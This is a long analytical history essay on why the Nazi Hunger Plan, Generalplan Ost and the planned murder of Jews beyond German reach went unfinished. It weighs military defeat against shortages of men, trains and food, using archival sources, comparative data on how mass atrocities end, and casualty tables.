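# Why the largest planned genocides were not completed: military defeat or lack of administrative capacity

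## The plans and the question of what stopped them

Between 1940 and 1942, Nazi officials drew up plans to starve or expel tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe. In January 1942, the head of the German security police also presented a list of the Jews of Europe, including those in countries Germany did not control. The regime meant to kill all of them. It murdered about six million Jews, caused the deaths of about three million Soviet prisoners of war and killed millions of other civilians before it surrendered in May 1945. But most of the people marked for starvation or removal survived and stayed where they were, and historians disagree about why.

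### What the planners intended and what happened

The Hunger Plan was the German plan of spring 1941 to feed the army and the Reich from Soviet land and let tens of millions of Soviet people starve. Its author was Herbert Backe, state secretary in the food and agriculture ministry. Adam Tooze's *22 June 1941* (2026), a reprint from his history of the Nazi economy, reconstructs Backe's reasoning. Ukraine had little grain to export because the fast-growing Soviet cities consumed most of the surplus, so Backe proposed to cut the cities off and take the grain. On 2 May 1941 he and other officials met General Georg Thomas, the chief economic expert of the armed forces' high command. The minutes, available in English as Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), record the expectation that many millions would starve if Germany took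 what it needed.

The minutes contain no exact number, and the wording "many millions" depends on the translator. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) translates the German as "tens of millions". According to Tooze, Backe put the "surplus population" of the Soviet Union at 20 to 30 million, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy, both repeated that range later in 1941. In an interview in Rees's *The Nazi killing mentality*, Tooze spoke of 30 to 40 million. Some reference works give a third range for the Hunger Plan, 31 to 45 million, but it was probably carried over from Generalplan Ost, whose figures it closely matches. Backe's own range is the safest to use.

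The historian Timothy Snyder estimates in *Bloodlands* (2010) that the occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens between 1941 and 1944. Prisoners of war were the largest group of victims. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Treatment of Russian POWs in WWII Paved the Way for Holocaust* quotes Snyder's estimate that perhaps 3.1 million prisoners died, almost 2.6 million of them from starvation or mistreatment in transit and the rest by shooting. Tooze estimates that hunger also killed as many as 700,000 civilians in besieged Leningrad, though other historians put the city's dead at a million. The part of the plan that called for emptying the occupied cities had lapsed by the end of 1941, when German officials found that they could not seal the cities off and began to let some food through.

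Historians also dispute whether this was a plan. Alex Kay has argued that the May meeting was as important as the Wannsee conference on the murder of the Jews. Arnold and Lübbers reply that the minutes record a demand by Backe but no decision by the others present, and that neither Hitler nor Göring ever signed the directive on economic exploitation then being drafted. Kay (2006), in *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder*, called the starvation policy "merely a concept" because the planners had no clear idea of how to carry it out. Arnold and Lübbers find that remark bewildering, given the detailed agricultural guidelines that followed on 23 May. Tooze points out that official instructions to thousands of subordinates referred to the policy. The dispute affects the explanation of what stopped the plan, because a policy with no method for carrying it out could fail even without military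 defeat.

Generalplan Ost ("General Plan East") was a series of plans the SS drafted from 1940 to 1942 to remove most of the population of Eastern Europe and settle Germans there over decades. One early version dealt only with the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed, from which the SS wanted to deport 1 million Jews and 3.4 million Poles. The plans became much larger after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Konrad Meyer, an agronomist on Himmler's staff, delivered a first sketch in July 1941 and a final draft in May 1942, which Himmler approved that July. According to Tooze, Meyer wanted to remove 80 to 85 per cent of the population of Poland, 64 per cent of Ukraine's and 75 per cent of Belarus's. The lowest total in the drafts was 31 million people, not counting Jews, but Tooze thinks 45 million is more realistic after allowing for births over the life of the programme. Yad Vashem's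 *Generalplan Ost* also gives 31 million, to be deported to western Siberia and replaced by 10 million settlers.

Those figures count the people to be removed. The drafts did not specify how many of them would die, although Tooze has no doubt that "evacuation" on this scale meant mass death. The historian Richard Evans goes further in his London Review of Books review, *Bloodlands*, and treats 30 to 45 million as the number of people the Germans would have left to die. The planners measured success by Germanisation instead. In the text of June 1942, reproduced in the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's exhibition catalogue *Wissenschaft Planung Vertreibung*, they counted a region as Germanised once Germans owned the land and once the self-employed, the officials, the salaried staff, the better-placed workers and their families were German.

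The SS carried out only a small part of this. It had displaced 305,000 people from annexed Poland by the end of 1940, and between November 1942 and August 1943 it expelled Poles from the Zamość region as a trial run. Larger tolls for Generalplan Ost include other crimes. Evans, for instance, describes the siege of Leningrad and the deaths of the prisoners as a start on the scheme, but those deaths already belong to the Hunger Plan, so adding the two tolls would count the same people twice. Yad Vashem dates the loss of interest in Generalplan Ost to the aftermath of Stalingrad, where German forces surrendered in February 1943.

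Of the plans, the one to kill Jews beyond German control has the least written detail. On 20 January 1942 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, chaired a conference of officials at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate what the regime called the Final Solution. 70 Voices notes that his list of Jewish populations covered enemies such as Britain and neutral countries such as Sweden and Spain. Yad Vashem's *Reich Secret Document*, a text of the conference protocol, gives the total as over 11 million. The University of Oregon's *Protocol of the "Wannsee Conference"* (1942) shows that Heydrich's staff divided the list into two parts. Part A, mostly territory under German rule, adds up to about 4.5 million people, and Part B, which includes Germany's allies, the neutrals, Britain and the Soviet Union, to about 6.8 million.

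Part B of the Wannsee list includes seven countries that were neither occupied by Germany nor allied with it: England, Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey (the European part only). It lists 424,500 Jews in these countries, 330,000 of them in England. An unknown share of the 5 million listed for the Soviet Union was also beyond German reach. Ukraine and Belarus account for about 3.4 million of that figure, and many of the others lived behind the Soviet lines. For a country like Sweden, the list gives a population figure but no plan for reaching the people. Germany never deported the Jews of any of the seven countries, but no one in Berlin abandoned the aim, so the only end date one can give for it is the surrender of May 1945.

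| Plan | Planned toll | Toll reached | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger Plan | 20 to 30 million deaths (Backe, in Tooze); 30 to 40 million (Tooze, in Rees) | 4.2 million starved (Snyder) | End of 1941, as a scheme against whole cities |
| Generalplan Ost | 31 to 45 million people removed, deaths unspecified (Tooze) | 305,000 displaced by the end of 1940 (Tooze), then the Zamość expulsions | After Stalingrad, early 1943 (Yad Vashem) |
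| Killing of Jews beyond German control | 424,500 in seven countries, plus part of the Soviet figure (Yad Vashem) | No deportations from the seven | No date before May 1945 |

### The competing explanations

According to the defeat explanation, the plans stopped because the regime lost, or failed to win, its war. Snyder applied this explanation to the Hunger Plan in a 2010 Guardian article, *The Reich's forgotten atrocity* (reposted by the blog familierobertbleeker, 2024). He wrote that the starvation was to follow a quick summer victory, which the Red Army prevented.

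According to the capacity explanation, the regime lacked the personnel, transport and food to carry out the plans. Tooze told Rees that starving 30 to 40 million people was never realistic because Germany had so few forces behind the lines in 1941.

According to the labour explanation, the regime might have had the means to kill more people, but it cut back or postponed killing because it had come to need workers and feared revolt.

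Many historians, including Tooze, combine these views. In the interview he emphasises lack of capacity. In the book he writes that sealing off Minsk, Kiev or Kharkov would have taken a very large security operation, for which the army lacked the men while heavy fighting went on, and that officials saw no sense in antagonising civilians. Yet he traces the failure "fundamentally" to Germany never capturing Moscow or Leningrad, the two largest concentrations of the people it meant to starve, which supports the explanation based on military defeat.

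### Rate, years and binding limits

Where several causes were at work, we can judge how much each mattered by asking whether it was a binding limit, meaning that removing it, with all else held fixed, would have let the plan go further. Would more people have died if Germany had had twice as many trains and policemen in 1941 but the war had gone the same way? Would more have died if Germany had taken Moscow with the trains and policemen it actually had? The same test applies to the substitution argument, the claim that AI would replace the human staff and cooperation whose absence once limited mass killing, because extra capacity carries a plan further only where capacity was a binding limit.

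A simple relation keeps the two questions apart:

people killed = yearly rate the regime can sustain × years it keeps control

Lack of administrative capacity lowers the rate of killing, while military defeat reduces the number of years in which the regime can kill. Defeat can also shrink the regime's reach, meaning the territory and people that it or its allies actually control, which limits the total number it can kill. Under the labour explanation, the regime also kills more slowly, but by choice.

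In a hypothetical case, a regime plans to kill 12 million people. It can kill one million a year and loses control of the territory after three years, so it kills 3 million. With three times the staff and transport, it would kill 9 million before its defeat. It would also kill 9 million with its original staff and transport if it held the territory for nine years. Either change alone would leave the plan unfinished, but with both the regime would kill all 12 million in four years. Both capacity and defeat limited the killing, since relaxing either limit would raise the toll, and the question of which one "really" stopped the plan would have no answer.

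If the regime never loses control, even the slow rate completes the plan in twelve years. Anyone who argues that lack of capacity would have stopped the plans whatever happened in the war therefore has to show that the rate would have fallen towards zero or that the regime would have given up. Those who argue that defeat stopped the plans also have a burden, because the relation treats the rate and the years as independent, and in a real war they are not. A losing army needs its trains and policemen elsewhere, while one that has won may be able to spare them.

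The Hunger Plan and Generalplan Ost required very different annual rates of death or removal. Tooze describes the Hunger Plan as a scheme to kill tens of millions within the first twelve months of occupation, which means a rate of 20 to 30 million a year. The fastest starvation the Germans achieved was that of Soviet prisoners of war. On his figures, 2.25 million had died by the end of December 1941, at least 600,000 of them by shooting, which leaves some 1.65 million deaths from hunger, cold and disease in about half a year. That is a rate of 3.3 million a year, between a sixth and a ninth of what Backe's plan required, and these victims were confined and could not look for food. Generalplan Ost needed a much lower rate for much longer. If removals had kept pace with German settlement, which Himmler's staff spread over 20 to 30 years, removing 31 million people would have meant 1 to 1.5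 million a year. A shortage of men and trains could therefore ruin the Hunger Plan in a single winter, while Generalplan Ost depended first on Germany staying in control for a generation.

### What the archives leave out

Much of what historians know about these plans comes from documents the Allies captured. Arnold and Lübbers note that the contents of the 2 May meeting are known only from the one set of minutes used at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the leading Nazis. Notes on Himmler's plans for settlement after the war came to the same court from an American army intelligence centre at Freising, according to PHDN's *14 Dec. 45* (1945), a transcript of the trial. In 1947, an American prosecutor found the only surviving copy of the Wannsee protocol among seized files of the German Foreign Office.

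The unrealised plans that historians can study come mostly from defeated regimes, because regimes that win or outlast their wars keep their files closed. Outsiders can eventually detect a completed mass killing from the missing population, but a plan dropped for lack of trains or police may leave no evidence outside those files. Nearly every known unrealised plan is therefore associated with a lost war, whatever actually stopped it. This selection problem biases comparisons between regimes towards the defeat explanation. It has much less effect on evidence from within a single case, such as a dated report that a garrison is short of men.

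Prosecutors' use of the captured documents adds a further bias, since their task was to prove intent. PHDN's *26 Nov. 45* (1945), another transcript, records that the American prosecutor entered the 2 May minutes as evidence but chose to read out only the first two points, on feeding the army from Russia and on the millions who would starve. He left out the fifth, in which the officials noted that they would need special troops, perhaps from the labour service or the army's reserves, to secure the vast areas between the main roads.

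## The view that military defeat was the limit

Supporters of the defeat explanation point out that Germany killed quickly where it had control, and that most of its intended victims beyond the front line survived. In their view, the regime had the will and the means to continue, but it lost territory and was then defeated before it could finish.

### Killing on either side of the front

The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 75 to 80 per cent of the eventual victims of the Holocaust were still alive in mid-March 1942, and 20 to 25 per cent in mid-February 1943. Given a final toll of about six million, the regime killed 3 to 3.6 million people in those eleven months, or roughly 300,000 a month. At that rate, it would have taken about six weeks to kill the 424,500 Jews in the seven countries on the Wannsee list that were neither occupied by Germany nor allied with it.

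The comparison is crude, because most of the victims of 1942 lived in occupied Poland, close to the killing centres. To reach the Jews of London or Stockholm, the SS would have needed ships, long rail journeys and probably the help of local police. But even at a tenth of the speed, the killing would have taken only about fourteen months. The regime mainly lacked access to these people.

The front line divided the Jewish population of the Soviet Union. German units and local auxiliaries murdered nearly all the Jews who remained in the occupied areas. More than a million others fled east or left with Soviet evacuations before the Germans arrived, and most of them survived the war.

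The officials who met at Wannsee expected the start of each large deportation to "depend largely on military developments", according to Yad Vashem's text of the protocol. Josef Bühler, who represented the German administration of central Poland, asked his colleagues to begin there, arguing that transport was not a major problem and that the need for labour would not get in the way. By Heydrich's count, 2,284,000 Jews lived in that territory, about half of the total in Part A of the list. Bühler wanted them removed as fast as possible, so he had a reason to make the job sound easy, but the killing in his territory over the following year bore out his confidence.

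The officials also discussed the countries where Germany would need the consent of others. They expected little trouble in Slovakia and Croatia, and they proposed to impose an adviser on the Hungarian government. Martin Luther of the Foreign Office recommended waiting in the Nordic states, where he expected difficulties and where few Jews lived. The officials made no proposal for England, Spain or Switzerland, whose presence on the list makes sense only if Heydrich's staff assumed that Germany would dominate the whole continent.

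Historians disagree about whether the list extended beyond Europe. It gives 700,000 Jews for unoccupied France, far more than lived there. Peter Longerich and others think the figure includes the Jews of French North Africa. Dan Michman, a former chief historian at Yad Vashem, considers it a typing error. His explanation is more convincing, because the list counts only the European part of Turkey and includes no other colonies.

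### Plans that waited for a victory

The Madagascar scheme depended on a victory that Germany expected in the summer of 1940. After the fall of France, Franz Rademacher, who ran the Foreign Office's section for Jewish affairs, proposed that France give up the island, then its colony, so that Germany could deport the Jews of Europe there. In July, officials in occupied Poland took the idea seriously enough to stop building a ghetto in Warsaw. By mid-August, Heydrich's staff had drafted their own version, in which ships would carry four million Jews to the island over four years and the SS would police it. The drafts did not set out a programme of killing, but many historians believe that large numbers of the deportees would have died.

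The Royal Navy controlled the sea route to Madagascar, and the planners counted on peace with Britain to open it. Britain fought on, and the plan lapsed. In February 1942 Rademacher explained to a colleague that the war against the Soviet Union had made other territory available. The plan therefore stopped because Germany could not reach the island, though its shortage of ships may also have been a limit. The regime went on to murder most of the Jews already under its rule in Europe.

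*Elimination of the Jewish National Home in Palestine*, by Mallmann and Cüppers, describes an Einsatzkommando, a mobile SS unit of the kind that shot Jews in the Soviet Union, that waited in Athens in 1942 for orders to deploy. It would have followed Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's army into the Middle East, but the British stopped the army near El Alamein in Egypt. The unit's commander, Walter Rauff, had helped develop the vans in which the SS gassed people. The German weekly Jungle World, reporting on this research, puts the Jewish population of Palestine, then under British rule, at about half a million, including tens of thousands of refugees from Europe. Cüppers has since written that the Jews of Palestine only narrowly escaped the Holocaust.

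Other historians doubt that the unit had orders to kill every Jew it found. Similar SS units murdered many people in Poland in 1939 and 1940 but did not yet try to exterminate the Jewish population. Historians also disagree about what Hitler told Amin al-Husseini, the Mufti of Jerusalem, in November 1941. In the interpreter's record, Hitler spoke of annihilating the Jews living in Arab lands under British protection. According to the diplomat Fritz Grobba, he spoke of destroying the power that protected them, meaning Britain. Michman believes that a victorious Germany would have moved to kill the Jews of the region, but finds no concrete plan to do so.

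Tunisia is a partial test of this view, because Germany held it from November 1942 to May 1943 and Rauff led the SS there. His men extorted money from Tunisian Jews, forced them to work and murdered some of them, but they did not try to kill the whole community. A German report of January 1943 put the rations of Jewish labourers on a par with those of European workers. German control therefore did not lead straight to extermination, but Germany's hold on Tunisia was weak. Rudolf Rahn, the senior German diplomat there, reported on 1 March 1943 that no anti-Jewish policy would be possible at least until German forces had advanced into Algeria, and he suggested inciting pogroms at some later date. Rahn was waiting for a military success, which fits the defeat explanation, though it is unclear whether he was describing official policy or making his own suggestion.

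Japan's plans to attack the United States with biological weapons in 1945 are much weaker evidence for this view. Decades after the war, former servicemen described schemes to launch aircraft from submarines and drop plague-infected fleas on Californian cities. In one account, General Umezu Yoshijirō, the army's chief of staff, vetoed the idea in March 1945 because he feared what germ warfare would lead to. In another, Unit 731, the army's biological warfare unit, had planned to attack San Diego on 22 September, five weeks after Japan announced its surrender. The unit destroyed much of its evidence in August 1945, so historians depend largely on these late recollections. Only in the San Diego account did defeat prevent the attack, and neither account describes a plan to exterminate a population.

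### Allies who came to doubt a German victory

The prospect of defeat could also limit the killing before Germany lost any territory. In much of southern and eastern Europe, Germany relied on allied governments to hand over their Jews. A government that expected Germany to lose had a reason to refuse, because it would soon have to deal with the victors.

Romania fits this account best. In 1941, when victory looked close, its army and police murdered Jews on a huge scale. An international commission chaired by the writer Elie Wiesel concluded in 2004 that between 280,000 and 380,000 Jews had died in Romania and the territories it controlled. In the summer of 1942, the government agreed to deport most of its remaining Jews, nearly 300,000 people, to the Belzec killing centre in Poland. In October the dictator, Ion Antonescu, halted the plan, at first calling this a postponement, and the deportations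 never began. By then his army had suffered heavy losses and the German offensive had stalled at Stalingrad. During 1943 his government sounded out the Allies about peace, and late that year it began to let some of the Jews it had deported to occupied Ukraine return.

But the dates fit this explanation poorly. Antonescu stopped the deportations about five weeks before the Red Army encircled the German forces at Stalingrad, when few people could be sure that Germany would lose. Historians offer several other reasons. The papal nuncio, the queen mother and Jewish leaders appealed to him. German officials had snubbed his commissioner for Jewish affairs on a visit to Berlin. He also resented pressure to give up Romania's Jews while Hungary, his rival for Transylvania, was keeping its own. Heydrich had already predicted difficulties in Romania in January, and his example was unrelated to the war.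 He said Jews there could buy papers certifying that they were foreign citizens.

Bulgaria's conduct is harder to attribute to expected defeat. On 22 February 1943, three weeks after the last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered, a Bulgarian official signed an agreement to deport 20,000 Jews. In March, Bulgarian police rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria had occupied, and the Germans murdered nearly all of them at Treblinka. Within Bulgaria's old borders, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, protested against the plan, as did dozens of other deputies and leaders of the Orthodox Church, and the government backed down. King Boris then told the German foreign minister that he needed the country's Jews to build roads. Heydrich's list gives 48,000 Jews for Bulgaria, and almost all the Jews within the old borders survived.

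The Bulgarian government made both decisions in the same month and with the same news from the front: it handed over Jews who were not Bulgarian citizens and kept those who were. Its view of the war therefore cannot explain the difference, although that view may have made the king more willing to give in to the protesters.

Elsewhere in Europe, only some refusals to hand over Jews followed Axis defeats. In August 1943, a few weeks after the fall of Mussolini, Pierre Laval, who headed the French government at Vichy, refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship so that Germany could deport them. But Italian commanders in Croatia were already refusing to hand over Jews in 1942, and Slovakia stopped its deportations in October 1942, after sending away about 58,000 people. Croatia's own government delivered more Jews to Germany in May 1943, well after the German defeat at Stalingrad.

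Doubts about a German victory probably made it easier for Germany's allies to refuse deportations, but they were not the main reason in every country. Refusal protected people only as long as German troops stayed out. Germany occupied Italy in September 1943, Hungary in March 1944 and Slovakia that autumn, and in each country deportations began or resumed. These occupations are better evidence for the defeat explanation than the refusals are, because they show that Germany could still override an ally wherever it could send troops, even when it was losing the war.

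### How mass killings have ended since 1945

Military defeat ends mass killings less often than the Nazi case might suggest. Bellamy's *When states go bad* (2015) surveyed mass killings by states since 1945 and found that around half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had achieved their goals. Foreign armed intervention was extremely rare.

Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, break the endings down further. Their dataset covers 43 episodes since 1945 in which governments or armed groups killed at least 50,000 civilians. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* explains the coding. An episode starts in the first year in which the perpetrator kills more than 5,000 civilians. It ends with the last such year, provided that two years below that level follow. The researchers then classified each ending on the basis of a case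 study, and World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* gives the counts:

| Type of ending | What happened | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | The perpetrators achieved their aims | 16 | 37% |
| Strategic shift | They kept power and pursued their aims without mass killing | 16 | 37% |
| Defeat | An armed opponent prevented them from achieving their aims | 11 | 26% |

The researchers accept that other analysts might classify nine of the episodes differently. Even if all nine were counted as defeats, defeats would make up only 20 of the 43 endings. Domestic forces inflicted most of the defeats, according to the World Peace Foundation, and Conley and Hazlett attribute only four endings mainly to armed foreign intervention. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, is an example of defeat by a foreign army.

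Conley, then publishing as Conley-Zilkic, had earlier edited a volume of case studies on Guatemala, Burundi, Indonesia, Sudan and South Sudan, Bosnia and Iraq. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* (2016), which summarises the volume, concludes that before the 1990s most episodes ended after the perpetrators had used overwhelming force and largely got what they wanted, and that endings since then have depended on a wider range of pressures. It does not give the share of episodes that ended in each way.

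The post-1945 cases are a poor guide to whether Germany would have finished or stopped murdering the Jews if it had not lost the war. *How Mass Atrocities End*, an essay by de Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic in the Fletcher Forum of World Affairs, argues that most perpetrators use mass killing to achieve some other goal and stop when they have achieved it. The essay quotes a Guatemalan officer who said the army had "killed them enough", meaning that it had brought the Maya communities under control. In Nazi Germany and in Rwanda in 1994, extermination was itself the goal and mattered at least as much to the regime as its own survival. Both regimes spent resources on it that they could have used in their wars, and both genocides stopped only when an enemy overthrew the regime.

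The Nazi plans also differ in this way. The regime treated killing the Jews as an end in itself, so it had no obvious stopping point. The Hunger Plan was meant to supply food, and Generalplan Ost land for settlers. A government can drop or change plans like these when they stop serving their purpose, as perpetrators did in the 16 episodes that ended in a strategic shift. The comparative evidence therefore supports the defeat explanation more strongly for the murder of the Jews than for the other two plans.

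The dataset includes only episodes in which at least 50,000 people had died, so a plan that failed early for lack of men or transport would not appear in it. The dataset therefore cannot show how often a lack of capacity stops mass killing. It does include perpetrators who won, so it is less vulnerable to the selection problem that affects captured German records.

Classifying an episode as a defeat also doesn't show how much of the planned killing remained. De Waal and his co-authors note that most of the targeted killing in East Pakistan had ceased months before India invaded in 1971. In Rwanda, most of the massacres took place in the first three weeks, and the rebels won after the killing had peaked. In both cases, defeat ended a campaign that had already slowed. The Holocaust followed much the same pattern, since most of its eventual victims had been killed by early 1943. Defeat prevented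 Germany from killing the Jews it had not yet reached and those still alive under its rule.

### Failure inside occupied territory

The main objection to the defeat explanation is that Germany also failed to carry out its plans in places it held. By the end of 1940, when it had ruled western Poland for more than a year and was winning on land, it had displaced 305,000 of the 4.4 million people the SS wanted to deport from there, or about 7 per cent. It took Minsk in June 1941 and Kiev in September but did not starve either city on the scale Backe intended.

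Some comparative research suggests the same. *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* finds that since 1946, state failure has been associated with a lower likelihood that genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) will begin. It concludes that governments need the physical ability to kill on this scale. But the finding concerns how mass killing starts, so it cannot show whether a functioning but overstretched state like Nazi Germany would have finished the killing it had begun.

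The objection does not apply to the Jews of England or Sweden, because Germany never controlled those countries.

Defenders of the defeat explanation have a good but incomplete answer for Generalplan Ost. Germany held Kiev for little more than two years and Minsk for three, while the settlement programme was to take 20 to 30. Because the plan ran for only about a tenth of its allotted time, its meagre results are little evidence of whether it could have succeeded. The regime's loss of interest after Stalingrad also fits this view.

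The slow start in Poland is still a problem for this view. Over about the first fifteen months, the SS removed people at a rate of about 244,000 a year. At that rate, the 31 million removals in the draft with the lowest total would have taken more than 120 years. Defenders therefore have to argue that the SS would have worked several times faster in peacetime. They can point to March 1941, when the authorities halted deportations from western Poland because the army needed the railways for the attack on the Soviet Union. But Germany was not losing at that point, so the demands of the war slowed the deportations well before there was any sign of defeat.

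The Hunger Plan is the hardest case for the defeat explanation, because Backe wanted the deaths in the first year of the occupation and nobody could postpone them until the war ended. Defenders can cite Snyder and Tooze's points that Germany did not win quickly, so the army could not spare men to surround cities, and that Moscow and Leningrad stayed in Soviet hands.

This answer is reasonable, but it partly supports the rival case. It implies that people in Minsk and Kiev could find food because the continuing war left the Germans with too few guards. Prisoners of war, whom the same army did guard, starved in enormous numbers in the same months.

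Defenders of the defeat explanation could reply that Germany lacked reach in Minsk as well, because an army that cannot close the roads out of a city does not really control it. But if control requires enough guards to close every road, reach includes manpower, and the defeat explanation no longer differs from the capacity explanation. To keep the two distinct, defenders need to show that victory would have freed enough men to seal the cities and that the regime would still have wanted to use them that way.

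## The view that men, trains and food were the limit

Tooze called it unrealistic to starve 30 to 40 million people in land that Germany had already conquered. He told Rees that the army could starve prisoners of war because it held them in camps, but that starving an entire city proved "utterly unrealistic". He also blamed the planners, who worked far from the consequences of their figures. In his view, they had no concrete scheme, only calculations that made the German war economy look viable for 1941 and 1942.

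### How the plan was meant to work

The officials were short of staff before the invasion began. According to Arnold and Lübbers, the officials reported on 29 April 1941 that they had filled only some of the posts in the food section and that the Economics Ministry was late in supplying people. Thomas called the meeting of 2 May, seven weeks before the invasion, partly to deal with this shortage. He also wanted to discuss how to secure the land between the main roads, but Backe's demand for plunder dominated the meeting. On security, Harvard Law School's text of the minutes contains only a request for special troops and a note that the officials had yet to find out which areas most needed protection.

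The agricultural group of Economic Staff East, the body that was to run the economy of the conquered land, set out the method in guidelines dated 23 May. The group reasoned that Russia's grain surplus depended less on the harvest than on how much its people ate. It calculated that Germany could restore almost the whole peacetime export surplus by cutting consumption from 250 to 220 kilograms of grain per person and the horses' ration by a quarter. Across a population of about 170 million, cutting 30 kilograms per person would free roughly 5 million tonnes a year.

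In a normal year, an even cut of 12 per cent need not have killed anyone. But Germany would have had to ration food across the whole occupied country, and the planners refused because ration cards would give the population a claim on the German administration. They also expected the fighting to reduce the harvest for years. They decided instead to take all the food that some regions received.

The planners divided the country into a surplus zone, the black-soil districts of the south and the Caucasus, and a deficit zone, mostly the forests of the north. In a passage that prosecutors read out at Nuremberg, reproduced by PHDN (1945), they proposed to isolate the black-soil districts and stop all supplies to the forest zone, including Moscow and Leningrad. They estimated that the industrial regions around those cities and in the Urals drew 5 to 10 million tonnes a year from the farming areas.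 They wrote that many tens of millions of people would become "redundant" and would have to die or emigrate to Siberia, and that no trains would be available to take them there.

They allowed exceptions for the Caucasian oil district, which would go on receiving food, and for heavy industry in the Donets basin, which could continue because the basin lay in the surplus zone.

This geographical division would have greatly reduced the administrative work. The planners observed that in Poland, France and Belgium, farmers and consumers lived so close together that direct sales and the black market would defeat any attempt to seize the surplus. In the Soviet Union, long distances separated the farms from the factory cities, so Germany could stop the grain trains going north instead of policing millions of households.

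Kiev and Kharkov, however, are in the south, close to some of the best farmland in Europe, and German officials still tried to starve them. Feferman (2021), in *Dying Hungry*, quotes a report of 2 December 1941 by Professor Seraphim, a logistics expert in Ukraine, who proposed to free grain for Germany by "eradicating surplus mouths", meaning the Jews and the inhabitants of large Ukrainian cities such as Kiev, which would receive no supplies. By then the occupiers were applying the policy in the kind of place where its planners had expected the black market to make it fail.

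### Too few guards

Germany assigned nine security divisions to the rear of its three army groups in June 1941. They were weaker than front-line divisions and had many older soldiers, so 10,000 men each is a generous estimate. About 12,000 men of the Order Police, the uniformed German police, followed the army, along with about 3,000 in the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS killing units. Together these forces had about 105,000 men. By the end of 1941 roughly 60 million people lived under occupation, about 570 for each of these men.

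These figures are approximate because they leave out town garrisons, Himmler's SS brigades and German-recruited local police, and because the number of people who had fled east is uncertain. But even if the force was twice as large, there was one man for about every 285 inhabitants. Many countries today have one police officer for every 300 or 400 people, and those officers do not also have to protect an army's supply lines from partisans.

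If the Germans had tried to seal a city with a 50-kilometre cordon, posting two men every 100 metres in three shifts, they would have needed 3,000 men, and plenty of people could still have slipped through at night. Germany and its allies held more than 20 Soviet cities with pre-war populations above 100,000. Surrounding 20 of them would have taken 60,000 men, more than half of the security force, and left too few to guard the railways, bridges and prison camps.

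The calculation also points to a weakness in the capacity explanation. Germany invaded with about three million soldiers, so 60,000 men were only 2 per cent of the force. The high command could have taken them from the front but needed them more urgently there. The shortage of guards was therefore partly due to priorities in a war Germany had not won.

Christian Gerlach, a historian of the occupation of Belarus, agrees that the Germans could not carry out the original scheme with the troops they had. He argues that from the autumn of 1941 they turned the policy against groups they could isolate, especially prisoners who were unfit for work. Although Snyder emphasises the failure to win quickly, he makes a related point in *Bloodlands*. During the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, Stalin's government had police and party activists in the villages who could find and take the grain, whereas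 the Germans had no comparable organisation in the countryside to carry out the Hunger Plan.

Kay's complaint that the planners had no clear method is fair for Ukraine, but for the big cities of the northern forest zone they planned to stop the trains. Arnold and Lübbers note that his book also describes Soviet prisoners as perfect victims of the policy, which fits Tooze's distinction between camps and cities. The historian Johannes Hürter prefers the term "hunger calculus" to "hunger plan".

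### Prisoners, a siege and two occupied cities

In the winter of 1941, hunger killed very different proportions of the people under German control or siege.

| Group | Number of people | Deaths | Share who died | German control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war | About 3.3 million captured in 1941 | About 2 million by February 1942, including those shot | About 60% | Camps |
| Leningrad | About 2.5 million | 700,000 to 1 million during the siege | 28 to 40% | Siege by front-line troops |
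| Kharkov | About 450,000 | Up to 80,000 during the occupation | Up to 18% | Occupied but not sealed |
| Kiev | About 400,000 | Probably tens of thousands | No firm figure | Occupied, with some roadblocks |

The estimate of 2 million dead prisoners comes from the historian Christian Streit and is lower than Tooze's 2.25 million for the end of December. By either figure, prisoners died at a much higher rate than the inhabitants of the occupied cities.

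Confinement is the obvious explanation. People in Kiev and Kharkov could walk to the villages and exchange clothes or furniture for food, even though police sometimes confiscated what they brought back. Prisoners could not leave, and guards often shot civilians who tried to feed them. A camp also needed few German staff. Army regulations called for watchtowers and a double fence 2.5 metres high, and the Germans recruited some prisoners as camp police. The army could therefore hold more than two million men, even though it could not close the roads out of Kiev.

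But confinement alone did not kill prisoners. Germany took about two million prisoners in the western campaign of 1940, and very few of the French, Belgians and Dutch among them died in captivity. The army treated Soviet prisoners differently. On 21 October 1941 its quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, cut the daily ration for those who were not working to 1,487 calories, and the camps often provided less. At a meeting in November he acknowledged that these prisoners would die. About 1.3 million of the 2.3 million Soviet prisoners then in German hands were not working.

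Soviet prisoners were also in worse physical condition than most townspeople. Many had been short of food for weeks before they surrendered, and the German army then marched them for hundreds of kilometres. Some spent the winter in the open or in holes they had dug, and disease spread quickly. From October the army moved prisoners in open railway wagons, and about a fifth of those transported this way died, mostly of cold. Many prisoners would have died in these conditions even with somewhat better rations.

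Historians disagree about how much of this the army intended. Streit argued that those responsible deliberately made no preparations to feed the prisoners, but Arnold and Lübbers consider this disproved. The army captured nearly 1.5 million men in September and October alone, and its improvised supply system collapsed. If that was the main reason for the deaths, the same lack of capacity that protected people in the cities was killing prisoners in the camps during those months. However, Wagner's order suggests that by late October the army was choosing who would go hungry.

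The Germans never occupied Leningrad, so they did not need police to control its inhabitants. They used a field army to surround the city, while Finnish troops held positions to the north. Soviet officials reduced the death toll by rationing food and moving supplies and evacuees across Lake Ladoga. The siege shows that Germany could starve a huge city, but doing so took many front-line soldiers.

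Confinement cannot explain the difference between Kharkov and Kiev, because the Germans did not seal off either city. Kharkov was much closer to the front, and the troops stationed there took food from the city and the surrounding villages. The estimates for both cities are too uncertain for a precise comparison.

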